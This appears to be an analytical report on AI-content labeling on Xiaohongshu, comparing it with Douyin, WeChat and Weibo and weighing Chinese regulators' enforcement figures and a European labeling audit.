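Xiaohongshu also offers some AI tools, but it depends more on files made elsewhere and on whatever metadata they still carry when uploaded. If the metadata is gone, it has to rely on detection, which is difficult for the photographs typical of a lifestyle platform. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images generated entirely by AI but only 55% on genuine photographs partly edited with AI. A real hotel room with an AI-generated sea view is therefore harder to detect than a wholly invented hotel. Detectors trained on images from one generator also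 lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer, unfamiliar generators. These results don't come from Xiaohongshu's own system.

In early June 2026, Qian still found many plainly AI-generated videos without labels on both Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels. Qian checked informally, without drawing a sample or counting videos, so the findings cannot show which platform leaves more of them unlabeled. They also don't include a comparison with Douyin, where control of the generator ought to help most.

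### Where Xiaohongshu is stricter, and where it is not

The platforms have become much more alike in how they handle short videos. When CCTV News tested compliance with the CAC's rule that users choose a label before posting, its reporters found that Douyin, Tencent, Weibo and Xiaohongshu all had this step. Weibo had added four optional warnings, including ones for dangerous or disturbing content. JD.com and Baidu still let the testers post without choosing a label.

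The mandatory labels also cover fiction, marketing, reposts and personal opinion. An AI-generated advertisement fits at least two of the labels. If a platform lets the uploader pick only one, the advertiser could choose "contains marketing information" and leave out the AI label, although Article 10 would still require a declaration. The rule requiring these labels doesn't cover Xiaohongshu's picture-and-text notes, where the platforms' own rules matter more.

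Xiaohongshu is stricter than Douyin and Weibo about undeclared AI posts. It is the only one of the four platforms to announce that it will reduce the reach of ordinary undeclared AI posts it detects. WeChat has published a similar restriction, but it applies to public accounts and is part of a rule against unoriginal content. Douyin says it acts against people who deliberately evade labeling but doesn't specify how. Xiaohongshu has disclosed less than Douyin about metadata and, unlike Douyin and Weibo, has not publicized a way for readers to report missing labels.

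Xiaohongshu and WeChat introduced similar bans on automation in the same month. Xiaohongshu's ban covers comments and private messages as well as posts. WeChat's appears stricter on posts, because an article with no real human expression breaks the rule even if its author declares it as AI-generated. On Xiaohongshu, a single fully AI-generated note can keep its reach if its author declares it, it doesn't invent an experience, and software isn't running the account.

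Qian argues that Xiaohongshu is strict because of its business, since automated content threatens the human contact its community depends on, while platforms that earn money from traffic may have reason to tolerate it. This is plausible for Xiaohongshu, but WeChat has a different business and its ban is much the same. Douyin has now adopted a similar rule too, in the part of its business that most resembles Xiaohongshu's.

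That part is local services, where creators promote restaurants, hotels and beauty salons and sell vouchers for them. 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范，倡导真人真实探店、真心分享、真诚种草* (2026) reported in early December that Douyin had revised its AI rules for this content. Creators may not use AI to invent queues or crowds, or to show an AI-generated person visiting a restaurant and giving an opinion of it. For several types of business, promotional videos should in principle use real footage of the goods, premises and results. Creators may use AI to improve lighting or transitions, but not to make portions look bigger. Penalties include warnings, reduced reach, making a video visible only to its author and limits on selling.

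Like Xiaohongshu, Douyin treats an invented visit as a violation even if the post is labeled as AI-generated. Douyin's rules distinguish editing from invention more concretely than Xiaohongshu's do, and they include examples of violations and how to correct them. But they apply only to local-services marketing, while Xiaohongshu's ban on invented experiences also covers users who aren't selling anything.

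## What the enforcement record shows

### Xiaohongshu's own counts

Xiaohongshu released its largest enforcement figure in August 2026, together with the rule on AI virtual human accounts. 新快报 reported that the platform had added labels to an average of more than 300,000 undeclared AI posts a day since the start of the year. That average implies about 65 million labels by 7 August. If most of them went on new posts, Xiaohongshu was adding labels to roughly one in thirty of its nine million or so daily posts.

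It penalizes far fewer notes for faking something. On 27 November the platform gave totals for the year so far, which 中国宁波网 lists by type of violation:

- impersonating celebrities: 107,000 notes
- inventing experiences: 38,000 notes
- false personas: 36,000 notes

These add up to 181,000 notes in almost eleven months, or about 550 a day. Xiaohongshu adds 300,000 labels a day, so it adds 181,000 in less than fifteen hours. It also acted on another 11,000 notes for using AI to inflate traffic, but including them hardly changes the comparison.

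The gap doesn't prove that Xiaohongshu is lenient, since most undeclared AI notes may be things like cat cartoons, which need only a label. But the 300,000 figure is poor evidence that the platform catches invented hotel stays, which it counts separately and in much smaller numbers. Under the February rule, the platform should also reduce the reach of undeclared notes it detects. 新快报 mentions only the labels, so it is unclear how many of these notes the platform also restricted.

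Disclosure alone would have cured only the false personas, which make up a fifth of the 181,000 notes.

The summer figures are harder to interpret because many of the reported examples would be violations with or without a label. A Shuguanjia notice of 26 August, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *小红书整治AI应用乱象* (2026), reported action against more than 150,000 notes and 1,400 accounts since June, as part of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI. The examples include vulgar remakes of the classic novel *Journey to the West*, false warnings of extreme weather, disturbing cartoons based on Peppa Pig, and a course on registering accounts in bulk.

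A week later, according to DoNews, the platform said it had cleared nearly 120,000 fake AI notes between June and August. The notice was about invented clinic visits and homestays, but the November total includes only 38,000 such notes for the whole year. The summer figure may include impersonation and other fakery, or the machine-written summary may have garbled it. The 120,000 may also overlap with the 150,000, so adding them could count some notes twice.

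In December Xiaohongshu reported that it had dealt with 2,134 AI-altered videos and other items and 27 accounts in November, according to Securities Times' *事关治理“AI魔改”视频，小红书公告！* (2026). These figures come from a separate campaign against AI-altered videos, so the drop from the summer's totals is not evidence that violations have declined.

The platform also said it had helped police arrest a gang of six and had passed on leads about face-swapping and synthetic celebrity videos, but the report doesn't mention any charges or court outcomes. Six arrests are few compared with 107,000 impersonation notes, although one gang can run many accounts.

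### The missing denominators

The 300,000 labels a day cover only notes that the platform judged to be AI-generated and that users had not declared as such. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many AI-generated notes users post, how many they declare, how many undeclared ones the platform misses, and how many human-made notes it labels by mistake.

All the figures in the table are invented except the rounded total of nine million notes and the 300,000 added labels.

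| Notes per day | Labeling works well | Labeling works badly |
|---|---:|---:|
| All notes | 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| AI notes | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| AI notes declared by their authors | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Undeclared AI notes that the platform labels | 280,000 | 200,000 |
| Undeclared AI notes that the platform misses | 120,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Human-made notes labeled by mistake | 20,000 | 100,000 |
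| Labels added by the platform | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of AI notes with a label | 88% | 17% |
| Share of added labels that are wrong | 7% | 33% |

Xiaohongshu could truthfully announce the same figure of 300,000 in either case. In the first, a reader who sees no label can be fairly confident that a note isn't AI-generated. In the second, a missing label is almost useless as evidence of that, and one in three of the platform's own labels is wrongly applied to human-made work.

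Changes in the count over time would be just as ambiguous. If it rose to 400,000, the detector might have improved, users might be posting more AI content, or fewer of them might be declaring it. If every user declared their AI content honestly, the number of labels correctly added by the platform would fall to zero.

The total also combines easy and difficult cases. Reading an intact metadata identifier is simple and nearly certain to give the right answer, but it is much harder to tell whether a pasted hotel review is AI-generated. Xiaohongshu should be able to separate these cases because it has to record each file's class in the metadata. A daily count of each class would show how many authors declare their AI-generated content and how often the platform relies on detection alone, though it would cover images and videos better than text.

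Counting missed cases and false labels would take more work. The platform could have people check random samples of labeled and unlabeled notes, although even careful checkers often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a short review. It could also count the labels it withdraws after complaints, but many wrongly labeled authors won't complain, so this would give only a minimum number of false labels.

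### Whom the regulators named

In November 2025, regulators summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps over missing labels and ordered corrections, and some apps were removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). The main actions of 2026 had quite different targets from one another.

| Month in 2026 | Target | Reported result | Xiaohongshu's part |
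|---|---|---|---|
| February | Accounts posting unlabeled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalized; over 543,000 items removed | Not among the platforms listed in the press |
| March | Short videos with missing labels or staged content | Over 37,000 videos removed; 3,400 accounts penalized; 600,000 labels added | Credited, with five other platforms |
| April | AI tools that failed to label their output | Three ByteDance products penalized | Not involved |
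| Early May | "Self-media" accounts posting on current affairs and other sensitive topics | Over 98,000 accounts penalized | Not among the platforms listed in the press |
| July | Short videos breaking the labeling rules | Over 241,000 videos removed; 21,000 accounts penalized; 1.275 million labels added or corrected | Platforms not named |
| November | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 items removed; 3,961 accounts penalized | Three of its accounts cited as examples |

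Yonnex Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls the February action the first major one disclosed since labeling became mandatory. TechNode (2026) reported that the content involved included made-up stories, fake public figures and invented incidents. On average, each penalized account had about forty items removed. This suggests that the regulator targeted mostly habitual publishers of fakes and few ordinary users who forgot to declare a picture.

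Li introduces the list of affected platforms (Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat) with the word "including", so Xiaohongshu's absence from it proves little. Xiaohongshu announced its own penalty for undeclared AI notes in the same week. It cited the Seedance videos as the reason, but the regulator's order to step up inspections may have been another.

The April penalties applied to Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), Jimeng (Dreamina's name in China) and Catbox (an app for creating and sharing AI characters). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Because all three products generate or edit content, the case mainly concerns the duties of AI services and is weak evidence of how strictly the CAC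 enforces Article 6 against social platforms.

Xiaohongshu is part of the twelve-platform pilot on short videos that began in March, which Yicai Global (2026) describes as an order to test and improve labeling tools. In a statement that month, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China guides website platforms*, the regulator said that Xiaohongshu and five other platforms had "actively fulfilled their main responsibilities". The regulator was praising them for taking part in a cleanup. The statement does not compare the six platforms or report any test of whether their labels were correct.

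A national order followed in May. According to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026), platforms had until the end of that month to install the tools and until December to crack down on unlabeled videos, including old ones. In a follow-up that Digital Policy Alert dates to 10 July, the CAC reported that local regulators had summoned some small and medium-sized platforms for not applying the rules strictly.

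The short-video totals can't be used to measure AI labeling, because the same campaign covers acted scenes passed off as real life. By May the regulator had counted more than 520,000 videos removed since January, which Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) describes as "including staged or fabricated content". The July notice, in a machine translation carried by Webull, gives four groups of examples, with stories such as quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law or a father delivering takeaways with a baby. None mentions AI. The May action against self-media accounts also covered missing sources and undisclosed fiction, according to MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026).

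The official numbers are also hard to reconcile with Xiaohongshu's. The 1.275 million labels added or corrected over two months come to about 21,000 a day across the main platforms, while Xiaohongshu alone claims more than 300,000 a day. Most of its labels may go on picture-and-text notes, which the short-video campaign doesn't cover. The regulator may also count only corrections made in a special review, while Xiaohongshu counts every label its system adds automatically. The published accounts don't explain how either number was counted, so neither can be used to verify the other.

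The autumn results have a similar problem. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gives totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps for the CAC's campaign against AI misuse. Xiaohongshu's 150,000 notes and 1,400 accounts would each be about 3% of the corresponding total, if the periods match. But the campaign also covered violent content and harm to children, and a platform's share depends on its size, how thoroughly it searches for violations and how many its users post.

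In November the CAC cited three Xiaohongshu accounts among fourteen examples of AI impersonation. Two had used celebrities' faces or voices, or pictures of their relatives, to sell goods. The third had posed as a public figure to gain followers, according to China National Radio's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). The regulator said it had also taken action against platforms with prominent problems, but it didn't name them, so Xiaohongshu may have been among them.

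None of these reports names Xiaohongshu as a company penalized for failing to label. Space War reported that the CAC announced penalties against Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou in September 2025, but Xiaohongshu's was apparently for something else, since Li dates the first major labeling action to the following February. The lack of a reported labeling penalty may reflect good compliance, or it may equally reflect the regulator's greater interest in news, politics and public incidents, which matter more on Weibo and Douyin than on a platform known for travel and cosmetics.

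The regulators' record is better evidence of the risk to people who repeatedly post fakes. They can lose their accounts, and the authorities publicize examples. The risk for any single AI video is probably small. Users and companies in China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). February's 543,000 items equal less than 0.03% of that number, although many of the clips were never posted and many of those posted carried a label.

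### Testing labels from outside

Xiaohongshu and the CAC both have reason to publish large numbers, which make them look active. An outside tester can take content of known origin and check how the platform handles it. CCTV News and Qian both examined Xiaohongshu from outside, but neither measured how often it labels AI-generated notes. CCTV checked whether the app made uploaders choose a label, and Qian browsed without drawing a sample.

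A recent European audit shows how to test whether platforms label AI-generated content. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube against the expectations of EU law. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files, 15 of which contained machine-readable signs of their origin. They posted the files from an empty account without declaring them as AI-generated, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

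The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube, where the team posted only videos, 5 of 8. The samples are small: if the 17 files were a random sample, TikTok's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The failures are still informative because most of the files had their metadata intact. For example, TikTok missed both files from OpenAI's tools, although they carried standard provenance data.

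The team then downloaded what it could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original metadata. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files. Finding Xiaohongshu's name in the distribution fields of a picture saved from the platform would confirm that it writes the identifier.

Test uploads are simpler than what people usually post, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, using search terms such as "flood" and "war" as well as terms about AI. They examined by hand a random sample of 500, drawn from set groups. The platform had labeled only 33% of the posts on risk-related topics that they judged to be deepfakes. The deepfakes on these topics, labeled or not, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted content as generated or manipulated only if it had clear visible signs, so the 33% figure leaves out the most convincing fakes.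 They settled disagreements about some posts by discussion.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labeling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that was unlabeled, so missed cases can mislead readers as well as leave them uninformed. They also cite evidence that labeled posts can attract less engagement, which supports the worry that people who post on Xiaohongshu lose readers by declaring their use of AI.

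The 61% and 33% figures can't be used as Xiaohongshu's rates because the four platforms operate under different rules and the European upload test mostly used files from foreign tools that don't use the Chinese identifier. A test of Xiaohongshu would need files from Chinese generators, posted once with the identifier intact and again as screenshots, along with photographs partly edited with AI. It would also need genuine photographs and human-written notes to check for false labels, which the European test couldn't detect because it included only AI-generated files.

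The tester should also record the wording of each label. Measuring the loss of reach would be harder and would take many matched pairs, because two similar notes can attract very different numbers of readers by chance.

The European audit covered only images and video, so text would need a separate test. Without declaring any AI use, a tester could post truthful reviews written by hand, the same reviews polished by a chatbot, and reviews invented by a chatbot. The invented reviews could mislead customers, so the tester would have to write them about fictitious businesses and delete them quickly, as the European team did with its posts after a day.
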